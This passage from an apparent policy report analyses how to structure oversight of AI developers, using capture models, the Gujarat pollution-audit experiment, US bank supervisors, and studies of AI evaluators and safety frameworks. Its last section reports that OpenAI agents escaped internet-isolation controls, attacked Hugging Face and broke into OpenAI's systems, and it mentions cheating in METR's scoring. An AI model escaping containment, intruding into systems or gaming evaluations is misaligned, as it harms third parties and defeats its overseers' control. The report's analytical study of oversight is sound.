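If a second monitor investigates after an accident, it may find evidence of both the firm's carelessness and its earlier deal with the first monitor. The firm can then pay the first monitor only when the second wouldn't discover it, which makes deals more expensive. Hiriart and colleagues find that separate monitors are cheaper to keep honest, so it becomes worthwhile to investigate more accidents. The government also uses the first monitor more because it is harder to capture. This works even if both monitors are corruptible, though Hiriart and colleagues cite a model by Kofman and Lawarrée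 in which adding an incorruptible monitor limits the capture of the others.

For many years, Canada's Department of Transport set aviation safety standards, licensed carriers and crews, operated airports and air traffic control, and investigated accidents. Concern about its independence led the government to move investigations to a new body, the Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy, by contrast, merged two offices dealing with nuclear safety, a step that Hiriart and colleagues doubt was wise. Neither example shows how the change affected safety.

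The European Commission can both evaluate AI models before release and question developers about incidents afterwards. In this model of capture, combining those roles makes a regulator easier to capture. California's attorney general can also investigate incidents, but had no part in the Commission's evaluations and so has no earlier leniency to cover up.

Dividing oversight can also make corruption worse. In a model by Shleifer and Vishny, several officials set their bribes separately and together demand too much. Hiriart and colleagues object that the model fixes the amount at stake and that the government in it makes no attempt to improve the officials' incentives. High bribes may discourage a developer that wants to hide a breach, but they do more harm to a firm that has done nothing wrong and needs permission from several officials.

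### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on freeing overseers from dependence comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have to hire and pay a private auditor, which sends its measurements to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system over two years in a randomised experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the reform made four changes:

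- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, in unannounced visits called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

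Plants under the usual system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of a proper one, so some auditors probably didn't take all the required measurements. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of readings at these plants exceeded the limit, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

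The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. This rules out the explanation that the better-paid work went to auditors who were already more honest.

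The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the usual one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. A few plants under the usual system had extremely high readings, and capping such values reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues cite these plants' history of violations to argue that the readings are genuine.

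Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The compliance rate alone therefore understates the reform's environmental benefit.

The experiment also cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the reformed plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. For instance, back-checks would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. There is some evidence that the accuracy payments had an effect of their own. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the payments began, after allowing for existing trends, but the researchers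 did not assign that timing at random.

The experiment also doesn't compare one overseer with several, because the usual system already had dozens of separate audit firms. A plant could hire whichever firm it expected to be lenient. The reform took away that choice and added back-checks as a second check. These affected the auditors more than the plants, since the regulator received only summaries of them and couldn't use them to punish a particular plant. The findings fit the example in which either of two overseers can clear a developer and adding more overseers doesn't help.

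AI developers that choose their own evaluators are in much the same position as the plants under the usual system. However, honest reports had serious consequences in Gujarat, where the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. AI evaluators' reports rarely lead to anything so severe. Pollution readings are also easier to back-check than AI evaluations. Two laboratories measuring the same chimney should get similar results, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

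### The US government's testing centre

The US government's AI testing body may depend on both the Commerce Department and the White House. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which assesses new AI models, is a division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

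CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A small budget makes an overseer more dependent on developers for information. CAISSI also has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the parent institute in charge.

Critics fear that the technology industry could influence the White House, which could then have the centre's findings altered or muted. The Associated Press describes no finding that was changed. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. When the centre published its reports, anyone who wanted to hide a bad result had to do so before the report came out or persuade many readers to ignore it, whereas now a decision inside the government is enough.

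Others argue that closeness to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which could outweigh some loss of independence. Suppose the centre now finds 30 per cent of breaches and reports them all, and a larger budget would allow it to find 80 per cent. The public would then learn of more breaches than it does now as long as the White House suppressed fewer than 62.5 per cent of the findings. But suppression wouldn't be random, because a White House that wanted to protect developers would hide the most damaging findings first.

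OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That doesn't fit the simplest version of capture theory, in which companies want a weak overseer. But a developer might welcome a strong federal tester if it expected the tester to be friendly or to replace less friendly ones.

A second federal body that reported to the same White House office would add little protection, for the reason given in the last row of the table on the price of silence. California's attorney general and Britain's institute don't report to that office, so either one, if it had enough access to make a finding, could publish it even when the White House would rather keep it quiet.

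### Whether small overseers are easier to capture

Dividing one large overseer into several small ones may make each one weaker. In the example, two overseers resist capture because each costs 3 to win over. If they were instead halves of one overseer and cost only 1.5 each, the developer would pay 3 in total and hide the breach as before. Division works only if each half costs more than 2.5, which is five-sixths of the original overseer's price. Doubling the single overseer's price to 6 would be just as effective.

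There are reasons to expect the price of capturing an overseer to fall when overseers specialise. Laffont reports an argument that specialised regulators are easier to collude with, because an agency that deals with only a few companies knows them well and its staff may have few other places to work. In his model with Meleu, specialisation increases the share of a favour's value that the overseer receives.

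However, somewhat lower resistance wouldn't cancel the benefit in the numerical version of that model. If favours reached the two small overseers without any loss, the cost of keeping them honest would rise from 1.92 to 2.40 per breach, still well below the 3.36 for one large overseer.

Weaker investigation does more damage. If each small overseer finds proof only 40 per cent of the time, at least one finds it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the large one. Keeping the small overseers honest again costs 2.40 per breach, or 3.75 for each breach they find. That is only slightly less than the 4 that the large overseer costs, and they miss more than twice as many breaches. The government also has to pay for a second set of staff and equipment.

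There is little evidence on whether smaller or more local regulators are easier to capture. Laffont mentions work by Gilbert and Kahn suggesting that capture increased in the United States when state agencies replaced local franchising, which would favour smaller bodies. He also quotes Bardhan and Mookherjee's warning that it is hazardous to make "simple generalizations about relative capture" from theory alone.

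Laffont suggests that developing countries with few trained regulators start with fairly centralised regulation of highly technical services and divide it later, once they have enough experts. This advice may also apply to AI, because it depends more on the shortage of experts than on the countries' income. A government with twenty people who can test a frontier model could put ten in each of two agencies. If neither group were large enough to run its own tests, both would have to ask the developer for help, even though a single agency with all twenty could have done the work itself.

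## Overseers of unequal strictness

Overseers who agree on the facts can still disagree about the standard. If one accepts safeguards that another rejects, the developer has to decide whom to satisfy. A single overseer creates a similar problem when nobody can predict which safeguards it will accept.

### Compliance with an uncertain standard

The compliance condition suits a yes-or-no promise, but many duties are a matter of degree. For these, the chance of a penalty falls as the developer does more. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that an uncertain standard can lead a firm to do too much or too little. Calfee and Craswell discussed the legal applications in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

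In their model, a firm chooses how much risk *x* to create, which causes others an expected harm of *L*(*x*). Only afterwards does it learn the highest risk the law allowed. *F*(*x*) is the chance that this limit turns out to be below *x*, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. Let *x*\* be the best level of risk for society as a whole. Starting from *x*\*, the firm's gain from each extra unit of risk is

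[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*)

where *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which *L* and *F* rise with *x*. The first term is positive because the firm may escape liability, so it doesn't bear the full cost of the extra harm. The second term is negative because extra risk also makes the firm more likely to pay for all the harm, including harm that a law-abiding firm would have caused. The firm takes too much risk if the first term is larger and too little if the second is.

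This can happen even when the court is unbiased. In Calfee and Craswell's example, the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, and the firm will probably be more careful than it should be. The firm is most likely to be too careless when it ought to reduce the risk almost to zero, because the harm it would have to pay for is then small. Some of the catastrophic risks that AI developers promise to test for may be of this kind.

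A developer's choice of safeguard also depends on how uncertain it is about the threshold it must meet. Suppose a safeguard of level *x* costs the developer *x*, and it pays a fixed fine of 100 if the safeguard falls short of the threshold. It expects the threshold to be 60 on average, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the errors is 10, the developer's cheapest choice is a safeguard of about 77. At a standard deviation of 20, it is about 84. At 30, being reasonably safe from the fine would cost so much that the developer does nothing and expects to pay the fine.

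Calfee and Craswell find that some types of penalty can remove a firm's incentive to take too much care. If the firm pays only for the extra harm it caused by exceeding the limit, a slight breach costs it almost nothing, so it has no reason to stay well clear of the limit. Uncertainty then only makes it less careful. By contrast, if a breach makes the firm liable for all the harm, risk aversion leads it to take more care to avoid one.

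### One duty, two thresholds

Disagreement between overseers affects a developer much as uncertainty about one overseer does. Suppose two overseers enforce the same duty, each can levy half of the total fine, and the developer knows both thresholds. A safeguard of level *x* still costs *x*.

| What the developer faces | Safeguard if fines total 100 | Safeguard if fines total 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both overseers require 60 | 60 | 60 |
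| One requires 40 and the other 80 | 80 | 0 |
| The developer picks one overseer, which can levy the whole fine | 40 | 40 |

When both overseers require 60, the developer complies whether fines total 100 or 70, because complying costs less than either. When one requires 40 and the other 80, the developer's sensible options are to do nothing, satisfy only the lenient overseer, or satisfy both. If fines total 100, these cost 100, 40 + 50 = 90, and 80 respectively, so the developer satisfies both. If fines total 70, they cost 70, 40 + 35 = 75, and 80, so it does nothing.

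The average threshold is 60 in both cases. Disagreement raises the safeguard from 60 to 80 if fines total more than 80, but lowers it to nothing if they total between 60 and 80. A developer facing total fines of 70 would also do nothing if both overseers required 80, but overseers who decide together can choose a threshold that their fines are large enough to enforce.

The size of the disagreement also matters. With thresholds of 30 and 90 and total fines of 100, satisfying only the lenient overseer costs 80 (30 to comply plus a fine of 50 from the strict overseer), which is less than the 90 needed to satisfy both. The developer therefore does only 30, half of what it would do if both required 60.

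The safeguard also depends on which overseer has the larger fine. Suppose the thresholds are 40 and 80 and each overseer's fine is 35. Moving 15 from the strict overseer's fine to the lenient one's leaves the strict overseer with 20 and the lenient one with 50. Satisfying only the lenient overseer then costs the developer 40 + 20 = 60, less than the 70 in fines it would pay with no safeguard, so it provides a safeguard of 40 instead of none. But if fines total 100, giving the lenient overseer 70 and the strict one 30 lowers the safeguard from 80 to 40.

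Fines that grow with the shortfall avoid the worst outcome, in which the developer gives up on the safeguard altogether. Suppose each overseer charges 0.6 for every unit by which the safeguard falls short of its own threshold. Up to a level of 40, each extra unit saves the developer 1.2 in fines and costs 1, so it is worth providing. Beyond 40, only the strict overseer charges fines, so an extra unit saves just 0.6. The developer therefore stops at 40, whereas it would have gone to 60 if both overseers had required that.

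Making both overseers stricter can lead a developer to provide less. Suppose each overseer can impose a fine of 42.5, for a total of 85. A developer facing thresholds of 40 and 80 provides 80. If each threshold rises by 10, satisfying both overseers costs 90, and satisfying only the more lenient one costs 92.5 (50 plus the other's fine), so the developer provides nothing and pays the 85. Calfee and Craswell find that tightening an uncertain standard usually makes a firm more careful, but can make it less careful when the chance of liability changes very steeply around the standard.

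In the main example, the developer would rather have overseers who agree, whether their disagreement would strengthen or weaken its safeguards. Agreement on 60 costs it 60, while disagreement costs it 70 or 80. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* similarly finds that legal uncertainty makes firms worse off if larger breaches make enforcement more likely or sanctions heavier. A developer's call for one clear standard is therefore weak evidence that it would comply better under one.

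### Bank supervisors who take turns

The best evidence on overseers who apply the same rules with different strictness comes from US banking. A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to a federal supervisor. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Examiners visit the bank and give it a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and make it harder for the bank to open branches or merge.

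*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks. Comparing different banks would normally reveal little about the supervisors, because banks choose their charters and weak banks might choose one with a lenient supervisor. After the Riegle Act of 1994, federal agencies began accepting state examinations in place of their own, to reduce the burden of double examinations. State and federal supervisors then took turns examining each bank, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. This schedule made the comparison fair because it didn't depend on a bank's health.

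The data cover 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination were in the rotation, so the results cover only supervision of fairly healthy banks. Federal supervisors rated banks 0.095 points worse than state supervisors did (standard error 0.011), about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. The gap was largest, at 0.119 points, for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

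| Banks alternating between | Downgrades by the federal supervisor | Downgrades by the state | Upgrades by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed and a state | 476 (73%) | 179 (27%) | 65% |
| The FDIC and a state | 3,189 (60%) | 2,102 (40%) | 54% |
| Either federal agency and a state | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal supervisors as almost twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank, which slightly overstates the combined ratio of 1.6. The ratio is 2.7 for the Fed, 1.5 for the FDIC, and 2.2 for all downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors partly offset this strictness by upgrading more often, so the average rating followed a saw-tooth pattern.

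Banks changed their behaviour slightly. After a federal examination, they reported more capital, higher expenses, lower profits and more bad loans than after a state one. Each difference was about 3 to 5 per cent of the typical variation within a bank, and the evidence was weakest for higher capital. Federal strictness had no detectable effect on loan growth.

The rise in bad loans probably means banks admitted to more of their existing losses. Someone who judged supervisors by the figures banks report could easily conclude that the stricter ones made banks worse. Similarly, a strict overseer may get an AI developer to report more incidents even though its models have not become more dangerous.

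Banks also prepared for the stricter examiner. Their expenses, profits and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal examination. Agarwal and colleagues call this window-dressing and point out that it would make the measured gap in ratings smaller than the true one.

The 40-and-80 example shows that when overseers take turns, the outcome depends on how quickly a developer can adjust its safeguard. Suppose each overseer can levy a full fine of 100 in its own year. A developer that can adjust quickly provides 40 in one year and 80 in the next. If the fine is only 70, it provides 40 in the lenient year and nothing in the strict one. A developer that can't adjust between examinations must choose one level for both years. On average it faces the same costs as with two simultaneous overseers, so it provides 80 when the fine is 100 and nothing when it is 70.

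### Whether the lenient supervisors did harm

To check whether the stricter supervisors were simply too strict, Agarwal and colleagues looked at how banks fared where state supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40 per cent larger in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 65 per cent larger where the share of problem banks (those rated 4 or 5) was one standard deviation higher. The gap was also larger where banks had repaid less of their federal bailout money, and where the FDIC had sold failed banks' assets at a larger discount.

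These four measures overlap. When Agarwal and colleagues include them together, only the share of problem banks and the discount on assets still have a statistically significant link with the gap. A common cause, such as a weak economy, may also have led to both lenient supervisors and failing banks in some states.

The evidence on individual banks is stronger because it follows them over time. A one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was associated with a 40 per cent higher chance of it becoming a problem bank, after allowing for its average past rating and how much supervisors disagreed about it overall. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that lenient supervisors delayed corrective action. However, the outcome partly reflects supervisors' own judgement, because a problem bank is one they have rated 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues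 acknowledge that a causal reading would need further assumptions, and that the best number of problem banks isn't zero, because an economy needs some risk-taking.

They also consider two ways unequal strictness could be useful. A quick examination by one supervisor and a thorough one by the other might catch most faults at a lower cost, or a friendly supervisor might learn things that a bank would hide from a tough one. The first explanation fits poorly with state supervisors reversing federal downgrades. The second doesn't explain why the supervisors should take turns, since banks already had both kinds of supervisor before the rotation began.

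State supervisors were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap between the two supervisors' ratings by about 50 per cent, which suggests that state supervisors were trying to protect local jobs and lending. The two therefore disagreed most when banks probably needed the closest supervision. State supervisors also tended to be more lenient where their examiners had less training, had less experience and were less likely to move into finance later. Agarwal and colleagues take all three as signs of weaker staff.

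They find no support for capture as the cause. States with more official corruption were not more lenient, and supervisors whose staff often left for the financial sector were stricter. But they also use these job moves as a sign of skilled staff. If skilled examiners are both stricter and more employable, their strictness could hide some leniency among colleagues hoping for a job in the sector. State supervisors were about 30 per cent more lenient towards banks one standard deviation larger, which pay them higher fees. Larger banks are also harder to understand and employ more local people, so this result fits every explanation.

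### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, objected to an early draft in March 2012, arguing that state and federal supervisors constantly exchange findings and often examine banks together, so nobody can attribute a rating to one of them (CSBS, 2012). Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, similarly told Rehm, in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, that the difference comes down to who signs the report and talks to the banker.

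The later paper only partly answers this objection. It excludes concurrent examinations, and its results don't change when it leaves out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which the two supervisors examine jointly, but supervisors could still be in contact informally. If contact leads them towards the same rating, they would disagree even more without it. But if they agree on a downgrade and the federal supervisor announces it at its next examination, that supervisor would look stricter than it is. It is less clear why they would do this more often when local unemployment is high.

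CSBS also argued that a bank's condition can change between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, replied to Rehm that over 15 years such changes shouldn't consistently make one side look stricter. His reply is a good one because the schedule didn't make federal examiners more likely than state examiners to arrive after bad news.

Other objections led to clearer changes, or at least preceded them:

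- CSBS denied that ratings stay fixed between examinations and said that supervisors often changed them during the financial crisis. The draft had said that they do not change, while the later paper says that they rarely do.
- CSBS found no evidence for the draft's claim that banks had captured state supervisors. Seru conceded to Rehm that the evidence wasn't conclusive, and the later paper rejects the claim.
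- The federal share of downgrades fell from 76 to 73 per cent for banks under the Fed and from 65 to 60 per cent for those under the FDIC.

CSBS's most general objection was that a harsher rating isn't necessarily correct. State supervisors know local conditions, can solve many problems without a downgrade, and may curb excessive zeal. The figures on later distress answer this objection for the average bank in the sample, but they can't show that the federal rating was right in any particular case. CSBS also pointed out that federal supervisors had never classed the largest banks rescued by taxpayers as problem banks. Federal supervisors can therefore be strict with small banks and lenient with very large ones, much as state supervisors become more lenient when local jobs are at risk.

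### What the rotation does not test

The study compares two supervisors who take turns. No bank in the sample had only the strict federal supervisor, so the study can't show whether replacing state supervisors with federal ones would have made banks safer. A lone federal supervisor would lack the local knowledge that state supervisors have, and might behave differently without a state supervisor to share the work.

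Agarwal and colleagues come closest to that question by looking at the start of the rotation. Before it, both supervisors examined a bank in every period. Compared with similar federally chartered banks and thrifts (savings banks that mainly make home loans), banks that entered the rotation received ratings 0.081 points better. Their reported share of bad loans fell by 0.15 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that taking turns was more lenient than having the tougher supervisor present every time, assuming that the tougher supervisor's view had prevailed when both examined the bank.

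This result favours two overseers working at the same time over two that alternate, but state supervisors were present before and after the change. Banks also had fewer examinations in total under the rotation, so some of the effect may come from that reduction rather than from the federal supervisor's absence in alternate periods.

Merging the supervisors wouldn't remove all inconsistency either. Seru admitted to Rehm that examiners within the same agency see things differently. In the 40-and-80 example, one overseer whose examiners are equally likely to require 40 or 80 gives a risk-neutral developer the same expected costs as two overseers with half the fine each. A merged agency has to make its examiners' decisions consistent before it benefits from agreement.

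### When a firm can choose its overseer

A developer subject to two overseers has to consider both thresholds, while one that can choose its overseer has to satisfy only the one it picks. In the example, when fines total 100, letting the developer choose lowers its safeguard from 80 to 40. When fines total 70, it raises the safeguard from zero to 40, because the lenient overseer can then levy the whole fine for a demand the developer can afford to meet.

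The lenient threshold may fall below 40. If overseers want to supervise more firms for the fees or prestige, the strict one could attract the developer by requiring only 35, and the lenient one could respond by requiring 30. Customers can stop this race if they value a strict overseer's approval. If approval from the overseer that requires 80 brings the developer extra sales worth 50, the developer's net cost is 30, so it prefers that overseer to the one requiring 40.

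US banks can choose among three main federal supervisors, the Fed, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), by changing their charter or their membership of the Federal Reserve System. *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003) finds that competition among supervisors has benefits. Supervisors seem to specialise, so a bank that is changing its strategy can improve its performance by switching to a supervisor that suits it. Switching also lets banks escape examiners who try to minimise their own work.

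Rosen's earlier research was less favourable. According to American Banker's *Research Scan*, he found that banks that changed charters between 1980 and 1993 performed worse than similar banks that didn't. He suggested that their managers might be hiding bad news from the government by moving to examiners who didn't know the bank.

Rezende (2014) used differences in the fees that chartering authorities charge to isolate the effect of switching charters on banks' ratings. Banks that switched received better ratings afterwards, and failed more often than other banks with the same ratings. Supervisors therefore seem to compete for banks by rating newcomers leniently. This is compatible with Rosen's later finding, because some banks can gain from a supervisor that understands their new business while others gain only a flattering rating. For safety, though, the failures matter more than the average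 bank's performance.

Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues find that more banks opened in or moved to states whose supervisors were lenient compared with federal ones. They also give the example of Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that became a thrift in 2007 and so came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OCC had been scrutinising Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and the Fed had expressed adverse views about a type of adjustable-rate mortgage.

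Supervision can fail even when a firm can't choose its overseer. Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* gives the example of Northern Rock, a British bank that failed although it had only one possible supervisor. The article also argues that most of the world would have escaped the financial crisis if competition between supervisors had caused it. That is a fair objection to treating competition as the main cause, but it doesn't show that competition was harmless in the United States.

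AI developers can choose some of their overseers but not others. A developer that does business in Europe and California is subject to the authorities in both places, and can avoid either only by leaving that market. But it can choose its outside evaluators, much as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. A law that accepted a certificate from any approved body would also let the developer choose who certifies that it has met its legal duties.

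### Washington Mutual

Having two overseers is of little use if only one of them can act. Washington Mutual (WaMu), the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, had more than $300 billion in assets shortly before it collapsed in September 2008. It was a federally chartered thrift, so OTS was its main supervisor. The FDIC also oversaw the bank because it insured $188 billion of its deposits.

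A Senate subcommittee obtained examination reports and emails from both agencies and interviewed more than two dozen people. Its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that OTS had repeatedly identified serious problems with WaMu's lending, risk management and appraisals between 2004 and 2008. WaMu promised to correct the problems but didn't, and OTS took no enforcement action to make it do so until the bank was losing billions of dollars. OTS also resisted and sometimes impeded the FDIC's examinations.

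OTS was therefore lenient mainly about penalties. Its own examiners had found the faults, so findings from the FDIC would have added little unless the FDIC could act on them. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reports subcommittee chairman Carl Levin's criticism that OTS regarded WaMu as a "constituent" and responded to the FDIC's tougher approach with a turf war. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reports that the two agencies' inspectors general made similar criticisms in a joint report.

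The Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says* reports that John Reich, the former director of OTS, blamed the collapse on a $16.4 billion run on deposits after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The run may explain why WaMu failed that September, but not why the bank had left known faults uncorrected for years.

Agarwal and colleagues use WaMu as their leading example of inconsistent oversight. CSBS correctly objected that WaMu had no state supervisor, but a more important difference from the rotation is how much power the federal regulators had. In the rotation, the Fed and the FDIC could examine state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule and give their own ratings. CSBS explains that the FDIC had only backup authority over WaMu, and that the FDIC's own board, influenced by OTS and the OCC, had severely limited that authority. In the 40-and-80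 example, this is like a strict overseer that requires 80 but can't levy a fine. If the lenient overseer then asks for 40 and never penalises a refusal, the developer's cheapest choice is to promise improvements and make none.

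## How AI developers have responded to their overseers

Washington Mutual's supervisors found its faults years before the bank failed, but nobody forced the bank to correct them. Outside evaluators of AI models have a similar problem, because they can publish what they find but can't order a developer to fix it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks for public evidence that developers respond anyway.

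Researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Companies gave no specific and proportionate response to 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

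A mitigation counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the evaluator. Fixes that developers made quietly, or announced without that credit, were therefore not counted. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true share without a response would be 43 per cent. The coding could also overcount responses, because it relies on companies' own accounts of their fixes, and a safeguard that a company describes may not work.

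Later oversight can also weaken when an evaluator gets no credit for a fix that its work prompted. In Gailmard's model, credit for a discovery is one of the few things that stops an overseer from leaving the checking to others.

Developers may never have promised to act on outsiders' findings, so the 86 per cent isn't a rate of broken commitments. The study period ends in the month when the European Commission gained its power to fine developers, so nearly all the evidence comes from years when evaluators could do little more than publicise their findings. It suggests that publicity alone puts weak pressure on developers, but shows little about how they respond to overseers who can impose penalties.

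The headline counts combine findings made by one evaluator with findings shared by several, so they can't show whether developers respond more to overseers who agree. A fair comparison would have to allow for severity, because several evaluators are more likely to notice the same fault if it is serious, and a developer is more likely to fix it. The comparison would also involve few cases. Suppose several evaluators shared 40 of the 179 findings, and companies responded to 9 of those 40 and to 16 of the other 139. The response rate would be about twice as high for shared findings (22.5 per cent, against 11.5 per cent for the rest), but the difference could still be due to chance.

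Developers also do most evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models. Developers did 68 per cent of these evaluations. The same outside evaluators assess models from several developers, and some receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that developers control access to data, logs and models, so they largely decide what evaluators assess, who pays and what becomes public. Casper and colleagues could count only the faults that evaluators had enough access to find.

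### Scoring developers against their own commitments

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of them hadn't publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave no company more than a B-minus, and it gave six an F.

More developers have published frameworks since then, but the documents have large gaps. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored them against criteria for managing risk. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) notes that five large developers published and updated fuller frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical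 thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C-plus on the index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

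*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often this kind of change happens by tracing 710 commitments between consecutive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then checks whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

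In their accounts, developers properly identified about 36 of every 100 material changes. They only partially indicated another 34, for example by naming the type of commitment without saying whether it had become stronger or weaker, and didn't mention the remaining 30. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. If partial indications are counted as silence, developers were silent about 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. In nine cases, a developer replaced a file with a changed text but kept the same web address or version label.

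These figures depend on many judgements about wording. A Claude language model from Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Three repeat runs gave largely the same results, but they used the same model and so could have repeated its mistakes. No second person coded the documents independently.

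The European Union and California both impose duties on developers that revise their frameworks, but according to Zhu, neither requires developers to identify each commitment they changed. Two authorities that agree on a standard can therefore both leave out the same requirement. If a developer weakened its commitments, a regulator that checks conduct only against the current framework could still find full compliance, while a watchdog that kept the previous version would see the change.

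None of these scores measures how often developers ran the tests they had promised. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* comes closer by tracking violations as well as changes, and reports that developers seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. But the Midas Project looks for failures, so its list can't show how many commitments developers kept under the same pressure.

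### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had got around the controls isolating them from the internet and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Several overseers with very different access and powers then examined OpenAI.

| Who examined the incident | Known access | Power over OpenAI |
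|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own systems, records and staff | Can change its own practices |
| METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site, about 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with staff | Publicity, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| California's attorney general | Answers to subpoenas, which he calls inadequate | Can ask a court for penalties and changes in conduct |
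| European Commission | Answers to two rounds of written questions | Can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers |

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and other developers. Hugging Face examined its own systems and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.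 OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

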